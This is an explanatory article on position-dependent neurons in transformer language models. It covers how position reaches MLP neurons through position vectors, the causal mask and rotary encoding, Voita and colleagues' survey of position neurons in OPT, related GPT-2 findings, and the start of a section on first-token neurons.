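# Position-dependent neurons in transformers: position neurons, first-token neurons and massive activations

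## How the same weights can act differently at different tokens

Position-dependent neurons are units inside a language model that respond to a word's position in a text, sometimes largely regardless of what the word is. They occur in transformers, the neural network design behind nearly all current language models. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced transformers for machine translation. Some of the neurons track a word's position (position neurons), and others fire almost only on the first word. A few write values hundreds or thousands of times larger than normal (massive activations), usually at the first word or at punctuation, and the model's attention then tends to concentrate there (attention sinks).

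A transformer uses the same neurons, with the same weights, at every token. A neuron can still act differently at different positions because the vector of numbers it receives as input differs. How position gets into that vector explains most of the position-dependent behavior.

### Tokens, the residual stream and attention

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, and Qwen 2.5 has about 152,000. A table assigns each vocabulary entry a vector called its embedding, and the model then keeps one running vector for each token in the input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream and defines it as the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever one layer adds stays there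 until a later layer adds the opposite.

Attention layers and MLP layers (short for multilayer perceptron, also called feed-forward layers) alternate. An MLP layer handles each token separately, so attention is the only place where information passes between tokens. An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To update token i, the head takes the dot product of i's query with the key of each token j and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. Call this score ℓ(i,j). A softmax then turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

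a(i,j) = exp ℓ(i,j) / [exp ℓ(i,1) + exp ℓ(i,2) + … + exp ℓ(i,i)], for j ≤ i

The head averages the values with these weights, and a further matrix maps the average back into the residual stream.

The sum in the denominator stops at i because of the causal mask. Language models learn to predict the next token, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Token 5 can attend to five tokens, but token 1 can attend only to itself, so its attention weight on itself is exactly 1 in every head.

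### Normalization

In most current models, each layer rescales the residual stream before reading it. Two formulas are common, and *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained models, gives them side by side. With d the number of coordinates, g and β learned vectors, ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and ⊙ meaning coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication:

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − mean(h)) / √(variance(h) + ε) + β

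RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d + ε)

LayerNorm centers the vector and then scales it, while RMSNorm only scales it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed dropping the centering step because they suspected it was unnecessary. They got comparable performance and cut running time by 7 to 64 percent, depending on the model. The Llama family uses RMSNorm.

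Ignoring g and ε, RMSNorm rescales every vector to length √d, so an MLP layer receives the direction of the residual stream but not its size. RMSNorm also divides all coordinates by the same number, so if one grows to 1,000 while the rest stay near 1, the rest come out close to zero. Vaswani and colleagues normalized the stream after adding each layer's output. Llama-style models instead normalize a copy of the stream before each layer and leave the stream itself unnormalized, so nothing in the design stops a value in the stream from growing very large.

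### The neuron, plain and gated

Let x be the normalized vector at some token. In the GPT-2 family of models, a neuron computes

activation = σ(w·x + b)

and adds activation × v to the residual stream. Here w is the neuron's input vector, b a single number (the bias), v its output vector and σ a nonlinear function. The simplest choice of σ is ReLU, which returns positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. GPT-2 uses a smoothed relative, GeLU. Stack the input vectors of a whole layer as the rows of one matrix and the output vectors as the columns of another, and the result is the MLP layer as Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, write it: W_out σ(W_in x + b_in) + b_out. The GPT2-medium model has 98,304 such neurons.

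Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo use a gated form called SwiGLU, in which each neuron takes two dot products and multiplies them:

activation = Swish(w_gate·x) × (w_up·x)

Swish, also called SiLU, is z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). It is close to zero for very negative z and close to z for large positive z. A gated neuron consists of one row of the gate matrix, one row of the up matrix and one column of the down matrix, which is its output vector. Google's Gemma models use the same structure with GeLU instead of Swish.

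Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* that a gated neuron can fire with a strong activation of either sign. With a gate product of 3 and an up product of 2, the activation is about 5.7. If the up product is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, so the neuron subtracts its output vector rather than adding it. With a gate product of −3, the activation is only about 0.3 in size for either up product, whereas with ReLU it would be zero.

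### Neurons and channels

Much of the literature on extreme activations makes sense only if one distinguishes neurons from channels. A channel is one coordinate of the residual stream. The same channels run through every layer of the model, and each layer can add to them. A neuron belongs to one MLP layer, and its output vector generally has an entry for every channel. Vaswani and colleagues' base model had 512 channels and 2,048 neurons in each MLP layer.

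Massive activations occur in channels, and neurons produce them. If a neuron has an activation of 40 at some token and its output vector has the entry 25 in channel 7, it adds 40 × 25 = 1,000 to channel 7 at that token. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that the extreme values in Llama-type models appear in a few channels at a few tokens and come mainly from one or two early MLP layers.

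It is puzzling that massive activations occur in particular channels at all. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues had argued that no single channel should matter, because if you rotate the residual stream and adjust every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model computes the same function. (This isn't true of neurons, because σ acts on each one separately, so a rotation would change the result.) Yet *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found that in a 200-million-parameter model with 1,280 channels, a typical layer had 20 to 60 channels that reached values above 6, far out in the tail of the distribution.

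They replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike, and the outliers stayed. They then trained models with random rotations inserted between the residual stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, and the outliers disappeared from the stream, so a transformer evidently doesn't need them there. They still suspected Adam, the standard training algorithm, which rescales the update to each weight separately and so treats the coordinate axes as special, but they did not consider the question settled. A follow-up on the forum LessWrong, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, describes a cleaner comparison in which a network's parameters are rotated before training and rotated back afterward. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

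### What weight sharing guarantees

Vaswani and colleagues describe the MLP layer as "applied to each position separately and identically". Each layer has its own weights and applies the same weights to every token. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with a short code example in which identical vectors at every position produce identical outputs.

After training, each neuron applies the same function f at every token in every text, so its activation at token i is f(xᵢ), where xᵢ is the neuron's input at that token. Two tokens with the same input get the same activation, even if one is at position 1 and the other at position 900.

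The same token can produce different activations in different places, even though the weights are shared, because the input vector xᵢ depends on the token at i, all the tokens before it and, in some models, directly on the position i. This is true even in the first layer, because attention runs before the MLP and adds information from earlier tokens.

Using the same weights at every token also limits how position can affect a neuron. If a plain neuron fires on "the" at the start of a text but not on "the" five tokens later, w·x must differ between the two places, because the activation depends on the token only through w·x. A gated neuron has two such dot products, and position can affect its output only by changing at least one of them.

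### How position reaches the neuron

The most direct way to give a transformer position information is to add it to the token's embedding. GPT-2 and GPT-3 learn one vector pᵢ for each position i and add it to the embedding E(t) of the token there (*Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens*, 2025), so token t at position i starts out as E(t) + pᵢ. Vaswani and colleagues used fixed sine and cosine waves for the pᵢ, and got nearly identical results when they tried learned vectors.

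Two dimensions are enough to see the effect. Give a token the embedding (1, 0), and let the position vectors be p₁ = (0, 1) and p₅ = (0, −1). Ignore attention for the moment. The token enters the MLP as (1, 1) at position 1 and as (1, −1) at position 5. RMSNorm with g = 1 changes neither, since the mean square is already 1 in both cases. Now take a ReLU neuron with w = (1, 1) and b = −1:

| Position | x | w·x + b | Activation |
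|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 | 1 |
| 5 | (1, −1) | 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 | 0 |

With the same token and the same weights, the neuron fires only at the start. Its activation also depends on the token, since one with the embedding (−1, 0) gives −1 at position 1 and the neuron does not fire. A second neuron, with w = (0, 1) and b = 0, is a simple position neuron because it fires for both tokens at position 1 and for neither at position 5.

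Llama, Qwen and Mistral models add no position vector. They use rotary encoding, which acts inside attention: the head rotates each query and key, two coordinates at a time, by angles proportional to the token's position. For a query q at position m and a key k at position n, with R for the rotation, the score becomes

(R(m)q)·(R(n)k) = q·(R(n−m)k)

With rotary encoding, attention scores depend on position only through the distance n − m between two tokens. The positional effect is the same when token 50 attends to token 48 as when token 100 attends to token 98, so rotary encoding appears to give neurons no information about absolute position.

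Rotary encoding lets attention weights depend on distance. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves this for a text in which all tokens are identical. All queries and keys are then the same before rotation, so a head without rotary encoding would have to spread its attention evenly, while a head with it has uneven weights. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) proves that a single head can attend reliably to the previous token with rotary encoding, but not without any position encoding, though several heads in sequence may still manage it. Near the beginning of the text, dependence on distance also makes attention depend on absolute position, because there are few earlier tokens. A head that attends four tokens back can do so at position 5 but not at position 2, where its weights must go to some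 other token because they sum to one. This changes the head's output, and therefore the x that the next MLP layer reads.

That last step relies on the causal mask, which is enough by itself to give a model information about position. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained language models with no position encoding. At 1.3 billion parameters, the model had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 13.10, against 13.05 for the same design with learned position vectors. They then trained small classifiers to predict a token's position from its residual stream. After the first layer, the predictions were no better than chance. Within four layers they were informative, and by the middle of the network they were about as good as for the model with learned vectors.

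In a convincing control experiment, Haviv and colleagues trained a model without a causal mask to fill in blanks using text on both sides. Its perplexity was 147 without position encoding and about 4 with it. They suggest that a causal mask lets a model estimate how many tokens precede the current one. When they shuffled the earlier tokens in the causal model, its average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. This shows that the model uses word order, but it is weaker evidence that the model uses absolute position.

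Even without position vectors or rotary encoding, a neuron can respond differently to the same token at different positions. In a simple example with no normalization before attention, one head attends equally to the current token and all earlier ones, passes their vectors on unchanged and adds the average to the stream. The token "cat" has the embedding (1, 0), and four other tokens have the embedding (0, 1). At position 1, "cat" can attend only to itself, so its stream becomes (1, 0) + (1, 0) = (2, 0). At position 5, after the four other tokens, the average is (0.2, 0.8) and the stream becomes (1.2, 0.8). RMSNorm turns these streams into (1.41, 0) and (1.18, 0.78). A ReLU neuron with w = (1, −1) and b = −1 then has a pre-activation of 0.41 at position 1, so it fires, and −0.61 at position 5, so it outputs 0.

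The neuron here responds to how much other material attention has mixed in. That usually varies with position, but not always. If all five tokens are "cat", the fifth also ends up at (2, 0), so the neuron fires there too. Similarly, in a whole model that adds no position vector, the mask and rotary encoding can reveal position only when the tokens differ. If every token in a text is identical, all the values in a head are identical, so any weighted average of them is the same, and every position has the same residual stream at every depth, with or without rotary encoding.

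A special begin token always differs from the tokens after it. If the model attends equally to every token up to position i, the begin token makes up 1/i of the average, so the model can in principle work out the position from that share. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that one layer is enough to recover absolute position without position encoding, though trained models may use a messier method. Variance may be a second cue. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) cites a result by Chi and colleagues that in untrained models without position encoding, the variance of the hidden vectors falls at later positions, much as an average over more items varies less.

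Both cues are strongest at the beginning. The step from position 1 to position 2 halves the begin token's share, while the step from 500 to 501 barely changes it. Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, found the same profile in trained models with rotary encoding. They measured how much absolute position helps predict attention patterns beyond what relative distance explains. The effect was largest for the first five tokens, fell about fourfold over the next few, and was small after the first 25.

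Switching off the mask removed 80 percent of the effect at those first five tokens in Qwen-2.5-3B, 62 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 49 percent in Mistral-7B. Ruscio and colleagues attribute the rest to position information already in the residual stream, which is the part an MLP neuron could use. This split is approximate because it assumes that the two parts add up, and it depends on the averaging. In the Llama model, the residual stream's share is 39 percent at the first five tokens but 62 percent when taken layer by layer over the whole text. Part of that share comes from the first token, which attends only to itself, so its vector at every depth depends on its own embedding and no other token's. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the begin token's embedding with a random one in the Llama model, the residual stream's part of the effect at early tokens fell by 40 percent.

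### The same leak in image networks

Convolutional networks, long the standard design for image recognition, share weights in a similar way. They slide one small filter over the whole image, so the filter should respond to a patch the same way wherever the patch lies. At the border, the filter extends past the image, so designers usually pad the image with zeros.

Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, measured how much position information networks get from this padding. They froze image classifiers and trained a single small layer on top to output the same left-to-right gradient for every image. Its output correlated with the true gradient at 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but at 0.01 when the layer was given the raw image instead. On blank white images the correlation for ResNet was still 0.99, so the information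 did not come from typical scenes with sky above grass.

Removing the padding from VGG16 cut the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. Some of that drop may only reflect damage from removing padding the network had trained with. Adding padding to the small layer alone avoids this problem, and it raised the layer's score from 0.01 to 0.27 with one ring of zeros and to 0.40 with two. Position was also easier to read from deep layers of VGG16 than from shallow ones, as expected if position information spreads inward from the border. *Position, Padding and Predictions*, a larger follow-up by Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), again attributed the position information to zero padding.

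Vaswani and colleagues note that a transformer's MLP layer is equivalent to two convolutions with a filter one token wide. Such a filter never extends past the edge of the text, so the MLP cannot detect position from the border by itself. Attention supplies this information, and in far fewer layers than a stack of small image filters would need, because a token hundreds of places into a text can attend to the first token in a single layer.

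## Neurons that track absolute position

Position vectors and attention make position available to an MLP layer, but individual neurons need not use it. The main evidence that some do comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), which studied OPT, a family of openly available language models, at sizes from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Like GPT-2, OPT models add a learned vector for each position. Their neurons use ReLU, so a neuron counts as firing whenever its output is above zero.

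Voita and colleagues ran more than 20 million tokens through the models and counted "dead" neurons, those that never fired. In some layers of the 66-billion-parameter model, more than 70 percent of neurons were dead. While counting them, the researchers also noticed neurons that fired only at the first few positions of a text, whatever the text was about. This led them to look for position neurons systematically.

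### Measuring how much position matters

The search used inputs of 2,048 tokens from Wikipedia, a collection of mathematics problems and a collection of computer code. Using very different kinds of text helps to separate the effects of position from those of content. Wikipedia articles usually open with a definition, so a neuron that responds to definitions could look like a position neuron if tested only on Wikipedia. It would probably not show the same pattern in code.

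For each neuron, let f(p) be the fraction of inputs in which it fires at position p, and let f be its average firing rate over all positions. Voita and colleagues scored each neuron by the mutual information between firing and position, which measures how much knowing the position reduces uncertainty about whether the neuron fires. With T = 2,048 positions, the score is

I = (1/T) × the sum over p of [ f(p) log(f(p)/f) + (1 − f(p)) log((1 − f(p))/(1 − f)) ]

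The factor is 1/T because every input has full length, so all positions are equally common. A term of the form 0 × log 0 counts as zero. If a neuron fires equally often at every position, then f(p) = f, so all the logarithms and the score are zero. Voita and colleagues kept every neuron that scored above 0.05.

A neuron that fires at every position in the first half of the input and never in the second has an average rate f of 0.5. With natural logarithms, the bracket equals 1 × ln(1/0.5) = 0.693 at each position in the first half. The other term gives the same number in the second half, so the score is 0.693. No neuron can score higher, because 0.693 is the total uncertainty about something that happens half the time.

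Now suppose a neuron fires 60 percent of the time in the first half and 40 percent in the second. The average rate is again 0.5, and the bracket is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8 = 0.109 − 0.089 = 0.020 in both halves, so the neuron falls below the threshold. With rates of 66 and 34 percent, it would score 0.052 and pass.

The measure can miss a neuron that fires at only a few positions, even if position entirely determines its behavior. For example, a neuron that always fires at the first three positions and never elsewhere has an average rate of 3/2,048, or about 0.0015. The bracket is ln(2,048/3) = 6.53 at those three positions but only about 0.0015 at the other 2,045, so the average is 0.011, far below 0.05.

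This happens because the score cannot exceed the uncertainty about the neuron's firing in the first place, which is its entropy:

H(f) = −f ln f − (1 − f) ln(1 − f)

If position completely determines whether a neuron fires, the score equals the entropy H(f). A neuron that almost never fires has low entropy, because guessing that it is off is nearly always right. A neuron that fires everywhere except on the first three tokens has low entropy too, and also scores 0.011. The last column below gives the score divided by the entropy, which is the share of the uncertainty about firing that position removes.

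| When the neuron fires | Average rate | Score | Score / entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always in the first half, never in the second | 0.5 | 0.693 | 1 |
| 66% of the time in the first half, 34% in the second | 0.5 | 0.052 | 0.08 |
| 60% of the time in the first half, 40% in the second | 0.5 | 0.020 | 0.03 |
| Only on the first 18 positions | 0.009 | 0.050 | 1 |
| Only on the first three positions | 0.0015 | 0.011 | 1 |

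The threshold therefore admits some neurons whose firing depends very little on position and rejects others whose firing depends entirely on it. A neuron that fires at every position from the start up to some point, and never afterward, must cover at least 18 positions to pass. A neuron that fires only on the first token scores 0.004, which is too low to pass. So the threshold would exclude many of the neurons that prompted the search, and the published counts of position neurons probably omit most that respond only to the beginning of a text.

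Voita and colleagues do not give the base of their logarithm. With base 2, every score would be 1.44 times as large and 12 positions would be enough, but the three-position neuron would still score only 0.016.

Dividing by the entropy would remove this blind spot, but it would create a problem with neurons that rarely fire. If a neuron fires exactly once in a thousand inputs, that firing has to happen at some position, so the neuron gets a share of about 0.49 by chance. A survey based on shares would therefore also need a minimum number of firings.

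### Four firing patterns

Voita and colleagues sorted the neurons that passed the threshold by plotting how often each one fires at each position. They distinguish four patterns:

- Oscillating neurons switch on and off repeatedly as the position increases. In the clearest cases, the neuron always fires within certain ranges of positions and never fires outside them.
- Other neurons also have ranges where they always fire and ranges where they never do, but without oscillating. Most of them have a single cutoff, so they fire only before or only after a certain position.
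- A third group reaches only one of the two extremes. For example, a neuron might never fire in the first few hundred positions and then fire on some tokens but not on others.
- The remaining neurons fire at a rate that clearly varies with position but never stays at 0 or 100 percent. These tend to have the lowest scores.

Each pattern has a strong and a weak version. In the weak version of the first three, the rate comes close to 0 or 100 percent without reaching it. In the last group, the two versions differ in whether the rate changes smoothly from one position to the next or jumps around.

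A simplified calculation shows how a single neuron can produce any of these patterns. If one ignores attention and normalization, a ReLU neuron fires on token t at position i when

w·E(t) + w·p(i) + b > 0

where E(t) is the token's embedding and p(i) is the position vector. The first term depends only on the token and the rest only on the position. Suppose that the token term lies between −1 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. If the position part is 3 in some ranges and −3 in others, the sum is always at least 2 or at most −2, and no token can change whether the neuron fires. If the position part is −3 in one range and 0 elsewhere, the neuron never fires in that range and depends on the token everywhere else, which is the third pattern. If the position part only moves between −0.5 and 0.5, position makes firing more or less likely but never decides it, as in the last group.

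A neuron oscillates only if w·p(i) rises and falls many times as i increases. OPT can learn this pattern easily because training can set each position vector separately.

Oscillating neurons are most informative in combination. For example, one neuron might fire on positions 1 to 100, 201 to 300 and so on, and a second might have the same pattern shifted by 50. Only the first neuron fires on positions 1 to 50, both fire on 51 to 100, only the second fires on 101 to 150, and neither fires on 151 to 200. Together they locate a token within 50 positions, but the pattern repeats every 200. More neurons with other shifts make the location more precise, and neurons with a single cutoff can distinguish one repetition from the next.

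The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, has a similar group of neurons. In its second layer, Voita and colleagues found ten strongly oscillating neurons whose firing ranges look alike except for a shift. The shifts are so regular that the neurons together cover all positions and none is redundant. Such even spacing is unlikely to arise by chance, which is good evidence that the patterns are not an accident of the threshold or the test data.

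### Where they occur, and what changes with size and training

The number of position neurons in the OPT models rises and falls once within roughly the first third of the layers and again in the rest. In the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, neurons that reach both extremes without oscillating are typical of the early layers, and oscillating neurons are typical of the later layers.

The first part of the network also contains most of the dead neurons, along with many neurons that detect a particular token or a short run of tokens. Voita and colleagues therefore suggest that early layers use position locally, to help detect simple patterns, and later layers use it to handle longer stretches of context. This remains a hypothesis because they recorded when neurons fire but did not switch any off to test the effect on the model.

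Size makes a large difference. In models with fewer than 6.7 billion parameters, oscillating neurons are the most common type of position neuron, and the larger models have none. Between 13 and 66 billion parameters, the neurons that reach both extremes disappear as well, and the model has more of those that reach only one. (The 350-million-parameter model is unusual in several ways. It normalizes the residual stream after each layer instead of before, and it has no dead neurons, but it does have position neurons.)

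All OPT models receive position in the same way, so a difference in the input can't explain the trend. Voita and colleagues conclude that larger models probably rely on something more meaningful than absolute position. They consider this consistent with experiments in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, where models trained on short tasks handled longer ones better with no position encoding than with absolute position vectors.

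That may be right, but the survey cannot show that larger models have less information about position, because it scores one neuron at a time. A neuron that fires 55 percent of the time in the first half of the input and 45 percent in the second scores 0.005, a tenth of the threshold. But if a layer has 400 such neurons and they fire independently, you can tell which half a token is in about 98 percent of the time by counting how many are active. Larger models have many more neurons per layer and could spread information about position across them in this way. Voita and colleagues did establish that individual neurons with sharp position patterns are rarer in larger models.

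Oscillating neurons also appear late in training. Voita and colleagues trained their own 125-million-parameter model on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and examined it after 50,000, 150,000 and 300,000 batches. The model had very strong position patterns at all three points, but oscillating neurons only at the last. A single cutoff is apparently easier to learn than a pattern with many cutoffs, although this evidence comes from one model trained on one dataset.

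### Position neurons in GPT-2

Gurnee and colleagues repeated the search in GPT-2. Their main aim was to find out whether models with the same design learn the same neurons when trained from different random starting weights. They ran 100 million tokens through five versions each of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and looked for neurons whose activations closely matched those of a neuron in each of the other versions. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 neurons, or just over 1 percent, met their criterion for being universal. In GPT-2 small, about 4 percent did.

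Position neurons were one of the recurring families. Using the same mutual-information method as Voita and colleagues, Gurnee and colleagues found neurons with a variety of position patterns, concentrated in the first three layers (layers 0 to 2). Similar position neurons develop in GPT-2 models trained from different random initial weights. GPT-2 and OPT also differ in training data and activation function, so position neurons are unlikely to be specific to OPT.

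In OPT, position neurons also occur in the later layers. This may be a real difference between the two families, but the focus on universal neurons could also explain it. If each training run produces different position neurons in the later layers, a search for neurons that recur across runs will miss them.

Gurnee and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that GPT-2 has position neurons at all. Training could put whatever a position neuron writes to the residual stream into the model's position vectors instead, with less variation from one text to the next. They do not explain why training uses neurons. One possible reason is that every layer reads the position vector, starting with the first attention layer, whereas a neuron in the first MLP layer adds its output only after that attention layer has run. A neuron can therefore provide a position signal to later layers without affecting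 the first attention layer. Nobody seems to have tested this explanation.

### Position neurons without position vectors

If position neurons only passed on information from position vectors, models without those vectors should have no position neurons. Haviv and colleagues found, as described above, that such models still encode their tokens' positions, but their classifiers used the whole residual stream, so the result doesn't show whether any single neuron tracks position. The classifiers were also less accurate further into a text.

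The proof in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* that one layer can recover position relies on the begin token's share of an even average. It uses three coordinates of the residual stream:

1. The first coordinate is 1 for every token. The second is 1 for the begin token and 0 for all others. The third starts at 0 everywhere.
2. One attention head computes its keys from the first coordinate alone. All keys are then identical, so all scores are equal, and at position t the head gives each of the t available tokens a weight of 1/t.
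3. The head takes its values from the second coordinate. Only the begin token has a 1 there, so the weighted average is exactly 1/t.
4. The head writes this number to the third coordinate, where the MLP layer can read it.

A neuron can now turn 1/t into a position pattern by applying a threshold. If we ignore normalization, as the proof does, a ReLU neuron with weight 1 on the third coordinate and a bias of −0.01 fires when 1/t exceeds 0.01, at positions 1 to 99. With weight −1 and a bias of 0.01, it fires from position 101 onward.

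A plain neuron whose only input is 1/t multiplies it by a weight and adds a bias. Because 1/t falls steadily as t increases, the result can cross zero only once. The neuron can therefore have one cutoff, but it can't oscillate or fire only on a band of positions in the middle of the text.

Making a neuron active only within a band of positions takes more than one layer. Let neuron A in the first layer compute ReLU(1/t − 0.01) and neuron B compute ReLU(1/t − 0.02). A is active before position 100 and B before position 50. A neuron in the next layer that adds A's output and subtracts ten times B's is positive only from position 48 to position 99. An oscillating neuron would need many such bands, and each extra switch between on and off would take more neurons in the layers below. Cutoffs later in the text would also need more precise weights, because 1/t changes less from one position to the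 next.

This fits well with a result from Voita and colleagues, who trained a second version of their 125-million-parameter model without position vectors. After 300,000 batches, this version had many strong position patterns, including neurons that fire only before or only after some position, but it had no oscillating neurons. The version with position vectors had them after the same amount of training. A table of position vectors can contain an oscillating pattern directly, while a model without position vectors has to build the pattern from a signal that changes in only one direction.

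Another possible explanation is that a model without position vectors learns more slowly and would develop oscillating neurons after a longer run, which Voita and colleagues did not try. Even with position vectors, these neurons appeared only in the last part of training.

They also propose that these models encode position through position neurons, but the experiment doesn't quite show this. In the construction above, attention puts position into the residual stream and the neurons only change its form. Finding position neurons in a trained model shows that information about position reaches them, but not that the model depends on them to represent it.

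Trained models are also unlikely to use exactly this construction. The construction makes position available after one layer, whereas Haviv and colleagues' classifiers did no better than chance at that depth. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (2024) describes a more gradual process. After the first layer, only the initial tokens have a distinct position component in their hidden states. Later tokens acquire one over the next several layers, and the paper suggests that they get it from the initial tokens.

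*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* compared attention heads across trained models and found that models without position encoding most resembled those that use relative position, in which attention depends on the distance between two tokens. They least resembled models with absolute position vectors or rotary encoding. Models without position encoding could still have neurons that track absolute position, because the same paper proves that once absolute position is in the residual stream, later attention layers can use it to compute distances.

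*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) raises a more serious objection. It describes models trained on data biased toward the beginning or the end of the sequence. Models with sine-wave position vectors or rotary encoding learned the bias at both ends, while a model with only a causal mask learned it only at the beginning. The paper concludes that the mask is not really a substitute for a position encoding and instead biases the model toward early positions. This is a fair limit on the theoretical result, which shows what weights could compute but not what training finds. The failure to learn the bias at the end is also roughly what one would expect if neurons depend on a signal that fades like 1/t.

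### Rotary models

Very little is known about position neurons in current language models. Rotary encoding is the dominant method in recent models, including Llama 3, DeepSeek-V3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, as *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025) notes. No survey of position neurons in a rotary language model seems to have been published, even in 2025 or 2026. Gurnee and colleagues' study of universal neurons included one small rotary model, Pythia-160M, but reports position neurons only for GPT-2.

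In principle, a rotary model can have neurons that track absolute position. The construction that produces 1/t works with any query matrix, so we can set that matrix to zero. Every query is then the zero vector, which rotation doesn't change. All attention scores are therefore zero, so attention is even and the head still outputs 1/t.

Most rotary models also have gated neurons, and a single gated neuron can use this signal to pick out a band of positions, which would take plain neurons two layers. Suppose a neuron's gate product is positive when 1/t is above 0.01 and its up product is positive when 1/t is below 0.02. With large enough weights, the activation is clearly positive only between positions 50 and 100. It is negative before that and close to zero afterward.

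There is only indirect evidence on whether training produces such neurons. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Behind RoPE* that the causal mask can make attention depend on position even without learned parameters.

Ruscio and colleagues measured how much absolute position affects attention in rotary models. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was the same size for natural text and random tokens, so the position information does not depend on meaningful content. Removing the single direction of the residual stream that best predicts position reduced the effect by only 3 percent, so the information also seems to be spread over many directions. A neuron could still read position from one of the remaining directions, but there is no sign of one main position signal that neurons would be expected to share.

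Ruscio and colleagues' results on model size differ from the OPT trend. They attributed 18 percent of the effect to the residual stream in the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, 35 percent at 3 billion and 36 percent at 8 billion, while the total effect stayed about the same. So there is no indication that position information in the residual stream fades as Llama models grow. But they measured attention scores rather than neurons, so this doesn't contradict the finding that sharp position neurons disappear in large OPT models.

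Other experiments suggest that rotary encoding leaves less position information available to neurons. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) compares a model that uses only additive position vectors with one that also uses rotary encoding. In each layer, the experiment removed either the position vectors or random vectors of the same size. In the first model, removing the position vectors did consistently more damage than removing random ones. In the second, the difference vanished after layer 2, so later layers no longer relied on the position vectors. A model with both encodings would therefore be less likely to have strong position neurons in its deeper layers, as OPT does, unless those neurons got position information in some other way.

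*Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) reports how well hidden states predict absolute position in NeoBERT, a text model in which every token can attend to the tokens on both sides. The predictions explained 99 percent of the variance in the first two layers of the version with added position vectors, but never more than 32 percent in the rotary version. These results are weak evidence about language models that predict the next token, because NeoBERT lacks a causal mask, the other main source of position information.

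Transformers can also recover absolute position without a mask, as rotary image models show. *How Vision Transformers Represent Position* (2026) examines transformers that divide an image into patches and rotate queries and keys according to each patch's row and column. These models build up absolute position through attention, using the edge of the image as a reference point. When the rotations were removed, classifiers could not recover position better than chance in any of the four rotary models. If only the early layers lack rotations, later layers can rebuild the information. In text, the first token could serve as the reference point.

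The closest thing to a position neuron in recent open models comes from T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*. It studies how models predict line breaks in text wrapped to a fixed width, using sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activations down into a larger set of learned features. Some of these features respond most strongly at one position and less on either side. But a feature generally combines many neurons or channels, so this does not show that any single neuron behaves this way. The task also depends on the distance from the last line break, not on absolute position in the text.

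Repeating Voita and colleagues' survey on a rotary model would take little compute, since they ran all their main experiments on a single GPU by loading one layer at a time. It would need a new definition of firing, because gated neurons are almost never exactly zero and can be strongly active with either sign. One could count a neuron as firing when its gate product is positive, or measure the mutual information between position and the activation itself. These methods would give different results for a neuron whose gate is always open and whose up product changes sign halfway through the text. Position would determine whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector, but its score would be zero if only the gate were measured.

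## Neurons that recognize the first token

Voita and colleagues' counts leave out neurons that fire only on the first token. Other researchers have since studied these neurons in Llama-type models, because a few of the neurons produce massive activations. These models add no position vector to the embedding. The neurons could be responding to a token's position, or to another property that usually only the first token has.

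### What attention does to the first token

Because the first token attends only to itself, Sun and colleagues point out, the attention layer reduces to a fixed linear map there. Let M_h be the product of head h's value matrix and its output matrix, and let x₁ be the first token's normalized vector. With H heads, the layer adds

M₁x₁ + M₂x₁ + … + M_Hx₁ = (M₁ + M₂ + … + M_H)x₁ = Mx₁

to the first token's residual stream. Queries and keys have dropped out, and M is the same for every prompt. In the first layer, x₁ is simply the token's normalized embedding. Llama 2's first MLP layer can therefore receive only 32,000 different vectors at the first position, one for each vocabulary entry. A neuron there that recognizes the first token must fire on nearly all of them, and on hardly any of the vectors that occur later in a text.

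For a later token i, the same matrices act on weighted averages. With a_h(i,j) for the attention weight in head h, the layer adds

the sum over h of M_h [a_h(i,1)x₁ + a_h(i,2)x₂ + … + a_h(i,i)xᵢ]

If token i gives itself a weight of 1 in every head, the attention layer adds Mxᵢ, which is what it would have added if i had come first. So the MLP layer can recognize the first token only because later tokens normally also attend to other tokens.

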